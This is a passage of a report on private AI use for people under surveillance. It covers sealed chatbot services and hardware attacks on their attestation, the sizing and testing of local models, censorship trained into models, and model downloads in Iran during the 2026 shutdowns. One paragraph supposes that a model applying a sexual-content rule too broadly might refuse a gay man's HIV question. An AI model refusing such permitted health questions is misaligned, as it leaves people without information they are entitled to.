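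Outsiders also need usable source code and logs to check Meta's service. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not yet fully reproduce Meta's server software from its source code. TechRepublic reports that Secorizon, another security firm, examined 40 sections of Meta's public verification logs in May 2026 and found that 30 had never moved past their initial state and 10 had not been set up. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could check the service at the time, but it does not show that Meta could read anyone's messages. Barczentewicz, who welcomes the service, calls its transparency "still partial" in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*.

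### Attacks on the protected hardware

In 2025, researchers published several attacks on the chips themselves. Two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, use an interposer, a small device that an attacker plugs in between a memory module and its slot. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit a weakness in the processor's memory encryption, which always produces the same result for the same data at the same address as long as the key stays the same. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic and works out secrets from its patterns. Battering RAM extracts secrets by making several addresses lead to one place in memory.

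Battering RAM and the similar WireTap attack only worked against an older type of memory, DDR4. TEE.fail also works against DDR5, so it affects the latest protection from Intel and AMD. The attacker must also have taken control of the server's operating system, but after a three-minute attack nobody can trust the protection, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation relies on the Intel or AMD processor beside them.

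The theft of attestation keys is the worst outcome for a chatbot user. An attacker with these keys can make an unprotected machine pass the phone's check. The app would then encrypt the user's question for a server that the attacker can read.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix this. According to *TEE Anchor*, a fix would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, so a software update could not repair chips already in use.

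The usual reply is that an attacker needs physical access to the machine, and *TEE Anchor* argues that guarded data centres therefore resist such attacks well. This is a good reply if the attacker is a burglar or a foreign police force, but it is weaker for the attackers a sealed service is supposed to exclude, namely the operator, whose staff can enter the building, and a government that can force the operator to let its technicians in.

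*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that uses software alone, without physical access, to extract a root secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret, so an attacker who has it could probably make a machine with outdated, vulnerable firmware look up to date. The safest response for a service is to stop accepting these processors.

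The published attacks apply to some services more than others. Meta's system uses AMD and Nvidia chips. Apple built Private Cloud Compute on its own processors, so attacks on Intel and AMD chips do not automatically apply to it, although the system now also includes machines in Google's cloud.

Even a successful attack gives a hostile state less than an ordinary provider's records would. If the service keeps no readable text, the attacker must already control the right server when the man asks his question. A police force that becomes interested in him a month later can't recover the question from the service. If nobody can direct his requests to a particular server, an attacker who controls one among thousands will probably not receive them. This makes a sealed service much safer than a temporary chat, even with the hardware flaws.

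Some experts want a stricter standard than protected hardware. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, an analysis in Tech Policy Press, found that such hardware cannot match the confidentiality of end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a conversation can decrypt it. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) consider AI that runs entirely on the device less worrying. Both pieces are mainly about AI in messaging apps, where one person may expose someone else's messages. For someone choosing where to type their own question, the relevant comparison is with the other chatbots they could use.

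### Trust in the chip maker and the app

A user of a sealed service has to trust the company that made the chip, because every attestation depends on its keys. If a government forced that company to sign false keys, the phone would accept a fake server. None of the attacks above involved a dishonest chip maker, so this danger is hypothetical, but the user cannot rule it out.

The app's publisher is a more immediate concern. The app reads the question before encrypting it and also checks the server, so a dishonest update could skip the check or send a second copy of the question elsewhere. Feisty Duck's *Messaging encryption has come a long way but falls short* argues that outsiders cannot reliably verify Meta's claims and asks whether anyone can trust apps whose source code is secret. Confer publishes its code, but people who use it through the website get the program from Confer's server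 and would have trouble noticing a change.

Public code and logs help even people who never look at them. If everyone receives the same version, one researcher who finds a hidden instruction to copy data can warn all users. This protection fails if the publisher can send a different version to one person, so an at-risk user should prefer a service that makes such targeting difficult.

### What a sealed service still reveals

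Whoever runs the network can see when a phone contacts Confer. In a place where few people use Confer, using it may attract attention, as using a VPN can. The sizes and timing of the encrypted replies may also reveal the topic, as they did in the experiments on ordinary chatbots, unless the service disguises them.

Every connection to Confer comes from an internet address, so users must either hide theirs with a relay or rely on Confer not to record it. The Ars Technica article therefore goes too far when it claims there is no way to tie users to their real identity through an email or internet address. Meta sends Incognito Chat requests through another company to help hide the user's address, but it can still know who owns the WhatsApp account. Paying for a service also leaves a record, because a card statement may show the service's name to the bank, or to a husband who shares the account.

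### What a local model asks the user to trust

With a local model, the user doesn't have to trust a server operator or a remote attestation, but he still has to trust the runner, which reads everything he types. A malicious runner could save his questions and send them later, and a badly written one might send error reports that contain parts of them. Privacy Guides therefore recommends only runners that have public source code, work without the internet and do not transmit personal data. As with a sealed service, public code helps because somebody else may find the problem first.

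The model file is a smaller risk than the runner. It consists mostly of parameters, which cannot open an internet connection by themselves. But an attacker could replace the file with a model that gives bad advice, or tamper with it to exploit a flaw in the runner. Some downloads also combine the model with a program. Llamafile, for example, packages both in a single file that the user runs like any other software, so that file needs as much trust as a runner.

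Privacy Guides advises people who download a model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, to look for a verified publisher and compare checksums. A matching checksum shows that the file is the same as the one on the website, but not that the publisher is honest. Privacy Guides says people who download models from Ollama's own library don't need to verify the files themselves, but they are then trusting Ollama to have done so.

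A person using a local model can keep the device offline, a protection that no online service can offer. Even if the program running the model is malicious, it cannot send the person's questions anywhere while the device has no connection. The app for a sealed service has to be online to work, so a malicious app can send the questions elsewhere.

A service that limits what its operator can read is the best online option for people whose phones cannot run a useful model, provided that their country does not block it. It may even suit some people better than a local model if relatives read their phones and the service saves nothing. A local model is better for people who fear that a government could force the operator to cooperate, or who would be in danger merely for contacting such a service.

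| Option | Who can read the text | What else remains visible | Quality of the model | Connection needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini | The provider, which may keep it for up to 30 days (ChatGPT) or 72 hours (Gemini) | Account, internet address, time | High | Yes |
| Online chatbot without an account or through a relay | The provider, and some relay operators | Time of use; address if there is no relay | High, though the choice of models may be smaller | Yes |
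| Encrypted history, such as Lumo | The provider while the model answers; afterwards only the user | Account, address, time, any payment | Usually better than a phone's | Yes |
| Sealed online service: Confer, Private Cloud Compute, Private AI Compute, Incognito Chat | Only the user, if the hardware, server code and app are sound | Contact with the service and its timing; often an account or payment; address unless a relay hides it | Usually better than a phone's; Confer's free model is limited | Yes |
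| Local model | Only people with access to the device, if the runner is honest | The download, and the runner and model file on the device | Lower, and limited by the device | Only to download it |

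## Choosing a model the device can run and testing its answers

The device's memory mainly determines how much weaker a local model's answers are than an online chatbot's. A good gaming computer can run a model about as capable as the best online ones from a year or so earlier. An old phone can run one that will tidy up a letter but gets many facts wrong. Someone advising an at-risk user can work out which models will fit the device without running them, but they have to test whether the answers are good enough for that person's questions.

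### How much memory a model needs

A device needs room for the whole model in working memory to run it at a useful speed. The size depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits that store each one. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

size in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 4 billion parameters takes 8 GB at 16 bits, the usual precision before quantisation, and 2 GB at 4 bits.

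The number in a model's name is not always the total parameter count needed for this calculation. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family includes a model called E4B, where "E" stands for "effective". According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, which describes the whole family, E4B has 4.5 billion effective parameters but 8 billion in total, so it takes about 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Another model, 26B A4B, uses only 3.8 billion parameters to compute each token, which makes it fast, but the device still has to hold all 25 billion in memory.

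Each model also comes in several builds. Google estimates that E4B needs 17.9 GB at 16 bits, 4.5 GB at 4 bits and 2.5 GB in a mobile build, which stores some of the parameters with only 2 bits. Ollama's versions of E4B are 6.6 to 9.5 GB, according to Quick Online Tips' *How to Run AI Locally on Your PC, Mac or Phone*. Someone who has read that E4B runs on a phone could easily download a file that their phone cannot load. They can avoid this by comparing the file's size with the phone's memory instead of relying on the model's name.

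The conversation takes up memory too. For each token so far, the program stores two lists of numbers in every layer of the model, called a key and a value, so that it does not have to process the earlier text again. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each layer has 8 pairs of keys and values with 128 numbers in each list. At 2 bytes per number, this gives:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

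A conversation of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, then takes about 0.54 GB. *Gemma 4 E4B*, a hardware guide from ApX, gives a lower rate for that model of 84 KB per token, or 0.66 GB for about 8,000 tokens. ApX allows another 2.5 GB for the software that runs the model on a computer, which brings the total for the model, conversation and software to 6.9 GB. Google's figure of 4.5 GB leaves out the conversation and the software. A device that can run the model for short questions can therefore still run out of memory when the user pastes in a long report.

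An app can never use all of a phone's memory. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* estimates that phones often have less than 4 GB left once the operating system is running. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* cites PrismML, a company that makes heavily compressed models, as saying that a single app can use only about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone.

### How fast the answer appears

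To produce a token, the chip normally has to read all the parameters from memory. The rate at which it can do this, the memory bandwidth, sets an upper limit on the speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth in GB per second ÷ model size in GB

The Edge AI and Vision Alliance puts phones' memory bandwidth at 50 to 90 GB per second, so a 2 GB model could produce at most 25 to 45 tokens per second. Measured speeds are consistent with this kind of limit. PrismML's Bonsai 27B takes up 3.9 GB, so its limit is 13 to 23 tokens per second, and PrismML reports 11 on an iPhone 17 Pro. A newer 2 GB model from the company reaches up to 34 on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, according to ITHome's *Ternary Bonsai 2 系列 AI 模型登场*. Both speeds are PrismML's own measurements, and older phones will be slower.

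Eleven tokens per second is about eight English words a second, faster than most people read. But many current models have a thinking mode that writes out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning runs to 2,000 tokens, the user waits three minutes for the answer to begin. In languages that need more tokens per word, everything takes longer and the conversation fills the memory sooner.

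Heat and battery life also matter. *A 27B Model Got Into an iPhone* points out that a phone can easily manage one 20-second answer, but half an hour of continuous writing is much harder. A man who has his phone to himself for only ten minutes in the evening may be better off with a smaller, faster model.

### Models for four kinds of device

On a phone with 4 GB of memory, an app can perhaps use 2 GB, if the phone gives it the same share as the iPhone above. Gemma 4 E2B needs 2.9 GB at 4 bits, which is too much, but its text-only mobile build needs 0.84 GB. Google's figure assumes its own software, LiteRT-LM, so the user needs a runner that supports it. Another candidate is LFM3-1.7B, which the American company Liquid AI released on 27 October 2026 and which takes up about 1 GB at 4 bits, according to ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*. Alibaba's MNN-Pocket-0.3B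 is 173 MB and might run on even older phones, but kv.by's *Alibaba представила компактную ИИ-модель MNN-Pocket-0.3B* reports that it understands only Chinese and English.

An 8 GB phone has room for the mobile build of E4B. Google's *Gemma 4* confirms that both E2B and E4B can run completely offline on phones. An iPhone could also run the 9-billion-parameter version of PrismML's Ternary Bonsai 2, released on 15 October 2026. It takes 2 GB because each parameter can have only three values. ITHome mentions versions for iPhones, iPads, Macs and computers with Nvidia graphics cards, but not for Android phones. Bonsai 27B needs a phone with 12 GB because it would use nearly all the available memory on an 8 GB phone and leave no room for a conversation.

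Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* that Google designed Gemma 4 12B for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory. The developers of Jan, another runner, are more cautious. According to Quick Online Tips, they recommend 16 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 GB for one with 13 billion. Both can be right, because Gemma 4 12B needs 6.7 GB at 4 bits, which leaves room for the rest of the system, but 13.4 GB at 8 bits. Some laptops could also run the larger version of Bonsai 27B, which takes about 6 GB.

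Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card for gaming computers has 32 GB of fast memory, enough to run Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits. The largest open-weight models need far more memory. Meta's Muse Spark Open can run on two Mac Studio computers with M5 Ultra chips, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

The speeds in the table are upper limits. They assume a bandwidth of 15 GB per second for the old phone, 50 to 90 for the newer one, 50 to 100 for the laptop and about 1,800 for the graphics card.

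| Device | Memory a model can use | Models that fit | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old phone, 4 GB | About 2 GB | Gemma 4 E2B, text-only mobile build (0.84 GB); LFM3-1.7B (about 1 GB) | 15 to 18 |
| Newer phone, 8 GB | About 4 GB | Gemma 4 E4B, mobile build (2.5 GB); on an iPhone, Ternary Bonsai 2 9B (2 GB) | 20 to 45 |
| Laptop, 16 GB | About 10 GB | Gemma 4 12B at 4 bits (6.7 GB); larger Bonsai 27B (about 6 GB) | 7 to 17 |
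| Gaming computer, RTX 5090 | About 30 GB | Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits (17.5 GB) | About 100 |

### How far local models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that a single top gaming graphics card, such as the RTX 5090, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data went up to August 2025, but Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, also fits this gap. Google DeepMind reports that the model scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Epoch lists 85% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months before Gemma.

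Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

Models that run on a phone are much further behind than the 6 to 12 months that people sometimes quote for any local model. Gemma 4 E4B scored 58.6% on GPQA Diamond and 69.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In Epoch's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 60% on GPQA Diamond by October 2024, and Claude 3 Opus had reached 70% on MMLU-Pro by February 2024. At its release, E4B was therefore about a year and a half behind on GPQA Diamond and two years behind on MMLU-Pro. The comparison is rough because different people ran the tests, and the warning about tuning applies here too.

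The investor Tunguz claims that E4B matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, but Epoch lists GPT-4o at 74% on MMLU-Pro, almost five points above E4B. The four benchmarks Tunguz names cover mathematics, science and programming, so they don't show whether a model can correctly tell a man where he can be tested for HIV.

Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. The comparison includes open-weight models of any size, even those too large for any phone or laptop to load.

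Google DeepMind's own scores show how much a user of the same model family loses with each smaller device:

| Test | E2B (old phone) | E4B (newer phone) | 12B (laptop) | 31B (gaming computer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 60.0% | 69.4% | 77.2% | 85.2% |
| General knowledge in several languages (MMMLU) | 67.4% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 88.4% |
| Medical questions with images (MedXpertQA) | 23.5% | 28.7% | 48.7% | 61.3% |
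| Finding details in very long texts (MRCR) | 19.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% | 66.4% |

Scores on very long texts fall fastest, followed by medical scores. Each medical question has five possible answers, so guessing would get about 20% right, and E2B gets only about 25%. The questions are for specialists and include images such as scans, so the result doesn't show how often E2B would get everyday health questions wrong, but it does suggest that medical knowledge is among the first things lost.

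### Wrong facts

Small models often give a false answer when they do not know the true one. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and admitting ignorance counts as neither. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives scores of −66 for Qwen3-8B, a model for a good phone or a laptop, and −78 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. A score of −66 means that Qwen3-8B got at most 17% of the questions right and at least 66% wrong. DeepSeek v3.2, which is far too large for a phone, scored −23.

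Thinking did not help Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5, whose thinking version scored −83 while the ordinary version scored −75. Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and it can make a wrong answer look well considered. Liquid AI recommends the thinking version for extracting data and answering from documents, but not for tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

A local model can draw its answers from stored reference articles. Survival LLM, a free program for Windows and Mac, searches a stored library of about 1.5 million articles from sources such as Wikipedia and the American health service MedlinePlus, and the model answers from what the search finds. In the developer's test of 22 questions about emergencies and first aid, the largest models got 21 right and the one for computers with 16 to 31 GB of memory got 14 right, according to Tom's Guide's *I found a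 free AI chatbot that works without Wi-Fi*.

With only 22 questions, the test gives imprecise estimates of the models' success rates. The Wilson method, a standard way to estimate the range in which the true rate probably lies, gives 78 to 99% for the largest models and 43 to 80% for the smaller one (at 95% confidence). The smaller model is almost certainly worse, but the test is too small to show whether it gets a fifth of such questions wrong or more than half. The developer ran the test on their own program, with an earlier version of the library, and nobody independent has repeated it.

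Still, the result is a warning for anyone with an ordinary laptop, because the smaller model failed on eight questions even with a medical library to search. Survival LLM shows the passages behind each answer so that users can check them, which may be its most useful feature. The developer recommends no model for computers with 8 GB of memory, but people can still search the library on them. An at-risk user with a weak device could do the same. Reading a reliable article about HIV offline is as private as asking a local model, without the risk of a made-up answer.

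Legal questions are even harder to get right because the correct answer depends on the country and the year. Google DeepMind publishes no separate score for them, and a user can't tell from a general score of 77% whether a model knows the criminal code of Uganda or the abortion law of Indiana.

### Languages other than English

People at risk of surveillance may write in Persian, Burmese, Uyghur, Swahili or a dialect of Arabic, but most published model scores come from tests in English. Lists of supported languages can also overstate how well a model handles each one. Google DeepMind trained Gemma 4 on text in more than 140 languages but claims ready-made support for only about 35. In the others, the model may write text that looks right but reads badly, or mix in words from a related language. LFM3-1.7B supports 16 languages.

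The multilingual scores in the table above have a similar weakness. MMMLU is an English knowledge test translated into 14 languages, including Arabic and Swahili but not Persian, Burmese or Uyghur. Google DeepMind gives only the average, so good results in Spanish and German could hide a poor one in Swahili. The Arabic questions are in the standard written language, so they don't measure how well a model understands a Sudanese volunteer who types in her spoken dialect.

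A model made for one language may do better in that language than a general model. Liquid AI trained a version of its 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5 for Japanese. *Introducing LFM2.5* reports that this version scores 58.1 for following instructions in Japanese, against 41.8 for the general version. The difference is much smaller on a test of knowledge in Japanese, 50.7 against 47.7. If this holds for other languages, a model tuned for Persian will probably understand requests in Persian better than a general model, but not know much more about Iran.

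A user who also reads English can ask the same question in both languages. If the English answers are clearly better, it may make sense to use English for factual questions and the other language for letters and messages. Asking the model to translate its own English answer can introduce new errors, such as a dropped "not" that is easy to miss.

### What quantisation costs

The loss from quantisation varies with the method and the task. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* compares two compressed builds of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B with the original. The smaller build, with about one bit per parameter, averages 76.1 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 85.0 for the original. PrismML describes this as retaining 90% of the original's score. The smaller build misses about 24% of the available points, compared with 15% for the original.

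The mathematics score drops only slightly, from 95.3 to 91.7. The score for knowledge and general reasoning drops from 83.1 to 73.4, and the score for following instructions drops from 78.4 to 65.8. Failing to follow instructions could do real damage. If the volunteer in Sudan asks for a report that leaves out every name, the model may leave one in.

A cruder method can fail in the opposite way. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* reports that a conventional "2-bit" build of the same Qwen model scored only 57.5 on a difficult mathematics test, while the larger Bonsai build scored about 90. The 2-bit build still scored 88.9 on general knowledge, so a few factual questions would not have revealed the problem. The "2-bit" label was also misleading, because the build uses 2.8 bits per parameter on average, according to The Decoder.

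Google offers Gemma 4 builds that it prepared for compression during training. It says they perform almost as well as the originals, but its overview page has no scores to support this. The scores in the table above do not come from the small mobile builds, so E4B will probably score somewhat below 76.6% on a phone.

None of PrismML's 15 benchmarks tests Persian or Swahili. Compression may harm such languages more than English, because if a model saw little Burmese in training, a smaller loss of ability is enough to make its Burmese unusable. The English scores don't measure this effect, so anyone choosing a build for such a language should test the exact file that the user will have.

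It is also unclear whether a large model with heavy compression beats a small one with light compression. *A 27B Model Got Into an iPhone* favours the large model for reasoning and writing and the small one for reading photographs, receipts and screenshots. PrismML obtained its scores on a data-centre chip with thinking mode on, so a user who turns thinking off to save time and battery will get worse results.

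### Knowledge that has gone out of date

A recently released model can still lack recent knowledge. Google released Gemma 4 12B in June 2026, but its training data stops in January 2025, so its knowledge was almost two years out of date by November 2026.

If a country has passed a harsher law against homosexuality since the model's training cutoff, the model will describe the old law as confidently as if it were still current. The woman in Indiana could get the name of a clinic that has closed, with nothing in the answer to warn her.

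A user can paste a recent text into the chat and ask about it. This works well for a short document from a source they trust, such as a page from a local human rights group, but someone may be able to detect the download.

### Political censorship in the model

A model running on the user's own device still avoids what its developer trained it to avoid. According to Anews, Chinese developers have dominated open-weight models in the past couple of years. China requires public chatbots to uphold what it calls core socialist values, and a company can train a model to comply. Such a model may refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 or repeat the government's account of the camps in Xinjiang. The Freedom of the Press Foundation gave a similar warning about Confer's free model. A Uyghur user could face this problem in addition to poor support for the Uyghur language.

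A model's name may not show where it comes from. PrismML released Bonsai 27B and Ternary Bonsai 2 under its own name, but made both by compressing Alibaba's Qwen models. Any political training in Qwen could survive the compression, and PrismML's benchmarks don't test for it.

Models from other countries also handle some topics poorly. Google's safety rules for Gemma 4 are meant to prevent sexually explicit content, and a model that applies such a rule too broadly might refuse a gay man's question about which kinds of sex carry a risk of HIV. Google DeepMind claims that Gemma 4 rarely refuses without good reason but publishes no refusal rate. Even a published rate would be of little use for predicting how often a compressed version would refuse, or how often the same model would refuse in another language.

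A one-sided answer is more dangerous than a refusal to someone who does not know the subject, because it is harder to notice. A dissident can check a model for one-sided answers by asking about events they know well, and by asking the same question about their own government and a foreign one.

### Which tasks suit a small model

A small model works best when the user supplies the facts. It can make a message to a landlord more polite, shorten a statement, suggest a gentler way to say something painful or pull the dates out of a letter. ASCII.jp lists sorting emails and extracting information from documents among the strengths of LFM3-1.7B. Quick Online Tips recommends phone models for quick drafts, translations and summaries.

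On a test of finding information in long documents of about 128,000 tokens, LFM3-1.7B scored 65.6, while Qwen3.5-9B, about five times its size, scored 87.1. The user should therefore give a small model only a few pages at a time and check important details against the original.

The model's translations are safe enough for getting the gist of a leaflet, but not for a medicine dose, a court date or anything the user will sign, unless someone who knows both languages can check them.

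Typing up the Sudanese volunteer's handwritten list of beneficiaries would be harder for a model. Google DeepMind lists handwriting recognition among Gemma 4's abilities. On a test of reading documents, the output differed from the correct text by 29% for the E2B version, 18% for E4B and 16% for 12B. Handwritten Arabic lists are probably harder to read than the documents in that test. The volunteer would have to check every name and number against the paper, so typing a short list herself might be quicker.

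Wrong answers cause the most harm when the user acts on them quickly and cannot check them. People who may have been exposed to HIV have to start preventive medicine within 72 hours, and they could miss that window if a model's answer gives them a week. Wrong answers about drug doses, whether a clinic records names, what the police may lawfully demand, and digital security carry the same kind of risk. For example, a small model may wrongly answer that deleting an app deletes its history, and the user may then hand over the phone believing it is empty. A local model also lacks the extra filters that online services use to catch dangerous answers.

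Personal advice can go wrong in a less obvious way, because much of the text about coming out that models are trained on comes from countries where it is legal to be gay. A model may encourage a man to be open with his parents without any question about what they would do to him. A fluent, sympathetic answer can still be harmful, as GLAAD's report on AI that recommends conversion therapy illustrates.

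### Testing a model for one person

Benchmarks can narrow the choice to two or three models. To find out whether one of them is good enough for a particular person, an adviser or a friend can put together 20 to 50 questions like the ones that person would ask. The questions should contain no real names, places or events from the user's life, because the runner may save them and other people may see them. They should be in the user's own language and style, with the dialect and spelling mistakes that he or she would normally use. A set of 30 might look like this:

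| Kind of question | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Make this complaint to a landlord more polite | 5 |
| Translating | Translate this paragraph of a health leaflet | 5 |
| Summarising | According to this page, who can use the clinic? | 5 |
| Health | How soon must someone start the medicine that prevents HIV after a risk? | 5 |
| Law and recent events | Is this act a crime here? (choose a law that has changed since the model's cutoff) | 5 |
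| Politics and identity | What happened at a well-known protest? Can a doctor cure homosexuality? | 5 |

The tester then goes through these steps:

1. Write down the correct answers before asking the model anything. For health, use a source such as the World Health Organization; for law, a local lawyer or human rights group. A confident answer from the model can sway someone who has not yet looked up the truth.
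2. Use the same model file, the same runner and a device with the same memory as the user's. Another build of the same model may give different answers.
3. Disconnect the device from the internet, and start a new conversation for each question so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.
4. Ask the questions about health and law three times. The program picks each token partly at random, so a model can be right once and wrong the next time.
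5. Mark each answer as correct, incomplete, wrong, dangerous or refused. Someone who speaks the language well should judge the answers that are not in English.
6. Record how long the answers took and whether the phone became hot or the app crashed.

Dangerous answers matter more than the average score. If a model gives even one dangerous answer to the health questions, the user should not rely on it for health, however well it did elsewhere. It may still be very useful for letters. The test should therefore produce a short list of what the user can use the model for and what they should ask a human or look up.

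A perfect score needs some caution too. By the Wilson method, a model that gets 30 out of 30 right could still be wrong about 11% of the time, and one that gets 50 out of 50 right could be wrong about 7% of the time. A 30-question test is useful for finding bad models, but it can't prove that a good one is safe for a decision about medicine.

To choose between two models, the tester should give both the same questions and count those that only one model answered correctly. If only the larger model was right on seven questions and only the smaller was right on one, the larger is probably better. If the split is four to three, the test has not shown a difference, and the faster model is the sensible choice.

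The tester should repeat at least the dangerous questions whenever the user changes to another model or build. The results remain valid as long as the user keeps the same file and settings, except for answers about facts that have since changed.

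## Getting the software and the model in countries that block or watch downloads

Anyone is allowed to download an open-weight model, but to use one, a person in a hostile state needs a good enough device, software to run the model, a model file of up to several gigabytes, a safe way to get the software and the file, and enough knowledge to make them work. In Russia, someone with a recent phone can probably still get both from ordinary sources. In Iran, the government cut nearly everyone off from those sources for much of 2026. In Uganda, the download may be easy, but many people's phones are probably too weak to run a model.

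### The device, the runner and the file

AndroidInsider.ru, a Russian website about Android phones, lists a minimum of 6 GB of memory for Gemma 4 E2B and 8 GB for E4B. The smallest models described earlier can run on a phone with 4 GB, though they give worse answers. An adviser should check the phone's memory first, so that nobody takes a risk to get a file their phone cannot load.

Memory has also become more expensive since late 2025, because AI data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips and this has caused a shortage. Makers of cheap phones can charge more or fit less memory, and either choice makes it harder for poorer users to get a phone that can run a local model. It is unclear how strong this effect is in Iran or Uganda, where many people buy used phones.

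The runner is small compared with the model. electrikman.ru's *Локальная LLM на Android*, a Russian guide from September 2026, recommends three ready-made Android apps: Google AI Edge Gallery, PocketPal and Maid. PocketPal and Maid can open a model file that is already on the phone, which helps if a friend has brought the file on a memory card. The guide also covers running llama.cpp in the terminal app Termux, but the user has to compile llama.cpp first, which few people will manage without help.

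AndroidInsider.ru puts the download at about 2.5 GB for E2B and 5 GB for E4B. The 2.5 GB download takes a little over an hour at 5 megabits per second and five and a half hours at 1 megabit per second. A connection that slow may well fail before the download finishes.

The cost depends on when the user downloads the file. According to the Associated Press's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026), people in Tehran at times paid about $7.50 per gigabyte during the shutdown. Afterwards, 30 GB cost about $2.25, or 7.5 cents per gigabyte. At those prices, downloading E2B would have cost about $19 during the shutdown and about 19 cents a few weeks later.

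The lower price may not have lasted. Novak (2026), in *Iran's Internet*, a December article for an opposition news site, accuses the government of raising the price of access while restricting it further. Someone who expects another shutdown should download the model while data is cheap, since it will still work without a connection.

### Refusals by companies and blocks by governments

A download can fail because a company refuses to serve the user's country or because the user's government blocks the site. *AI blocked two ways* (2026), from the censorship-monitoring project Voidly, distinguishes the two and lists Iran, Russia, Cuba, Belarus, Syria and Venezuela as countries where the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity decline to offer their chatbots. Voidly's *AI labs* counts nine countries where Claude is unavailable, eight for ChatGPT and seven for Gemini, but none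 for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. These counts come from the companies' policies, so they leave out government blocks.

Such refusals make local models more attractive, because a company that won't let Iranians chat with its model can't stop them from running someone else's on their laptops. But they still have to download the model file, and the most popular source is Hugging Face. Voidly reported in June 2026 that 16 governments blocked the site, including those of Iran, Russia, China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

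That number may be unreliable. By late November, Voidly's *Is Hugging Face blocked in Iran?* showed no verdict because the project had paused its checks of the site to review their source. The evidence that China blocks the site is stronger, but for the other countries on the list, an adviser should ask someone there to try it.

US sanctions also make it harder for Iranians to get American software. General License D-2, which the US Treasury issued in 2022, permits many tools for communicating over the internet, but each company has to decide whether its own product qualifies, and refusing the whole country is the simplest way to avoid a mistake. Apple runs no App Store for Iran, so iPhone owners there commonly use an account registered in another country. If Apple closes that account, the owner may lose access to updates for the runner.

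Hugging Face is an American company and has to follow US sanctions. Nvidia is American too, so its purchase of Hugging Face gives no reason to expect easier access from sanctioned countries. The purchase also has no effect on a foreign government's decision to block the site.

A VPN can get around both kinds of obstacle. Using one to reach a company that refuses users from a country usually breaks the company's terms of service, and using one to reach a site that the government blocks may break the law.

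### Iran during the 2026 shutdown

The Iranian government cut off the internet on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) estimates that this affected 92 million people. The shutdown also disrupted the National Information Network, the domestic network that carries Iranian banking, government services and local websites. People therefore could not rely on Iranian sites to download a language model that week either.

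The government was starting to restore access when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that the second shutdown began with disruptions in the early hours, that traffic dropped sharply at about 10:30 a.m., and that by about 3:30 p.m. it was nearly zero on the country's three main networks. This time the domestic network kept working with little disruption, and most Iranians could open Iranian websites but not foreign ones.

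A minority could still reach the global internet. Index on Censorship's *Offline by decree* (2026) describes a whitelist of users the government had approved as loyal. According to the Associated Press, senior officials had SIM cards with global access, and under pressure the government extended these to some professions. Everyone else had to get past the block, and few managed. Gulf Times' *How Iranians are communicating in the face of internet blackout* reports that the circumvention service Psiphon had up to 6 million daily users in Iran before the shutdown and fewer than 100,000 during it.

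The Iranian Labour News Agency (ILNA) recommended local models to its readers in an article on open-source tools for running AI without the internet. The article has no date, but it describes the global internet as blocked with no known time of return. It probably dates from the second shutdown, when Iranian websites still worked. ILNA lists privacy as the first advantage, because no data leaves the computer, and then the lack of a monthly fee.

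ILNA recommends Ollama for a quick start, Jan for ordinary users who want something like ChatGPT, AnythingLLM for questions about the user's own documents, and LocalAI for professional developers. The models it names are Mistral and Meta's Llama 3. It advises a computer with at least 16 GB of memory and a graphics card with at least 8 GB of video memory, so the article doesn't help readers who have only a phone.

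In the article, ILNA also warns readers that they need a tool to get past "sanctions" to open the websites of Ollama and AnythingLLM. This means that the sites, or the companies that host them, block visitors from Iran, since Iranians call their own government's censorship "filtering". ILNA gives no such warning for the other two programs. But a tool that makes an Iranian visitor appear to be in another country needs a connection to that country, which almost nobody had. ILNA therefore added that readers could download the models from Iranian sites that were still reachable.

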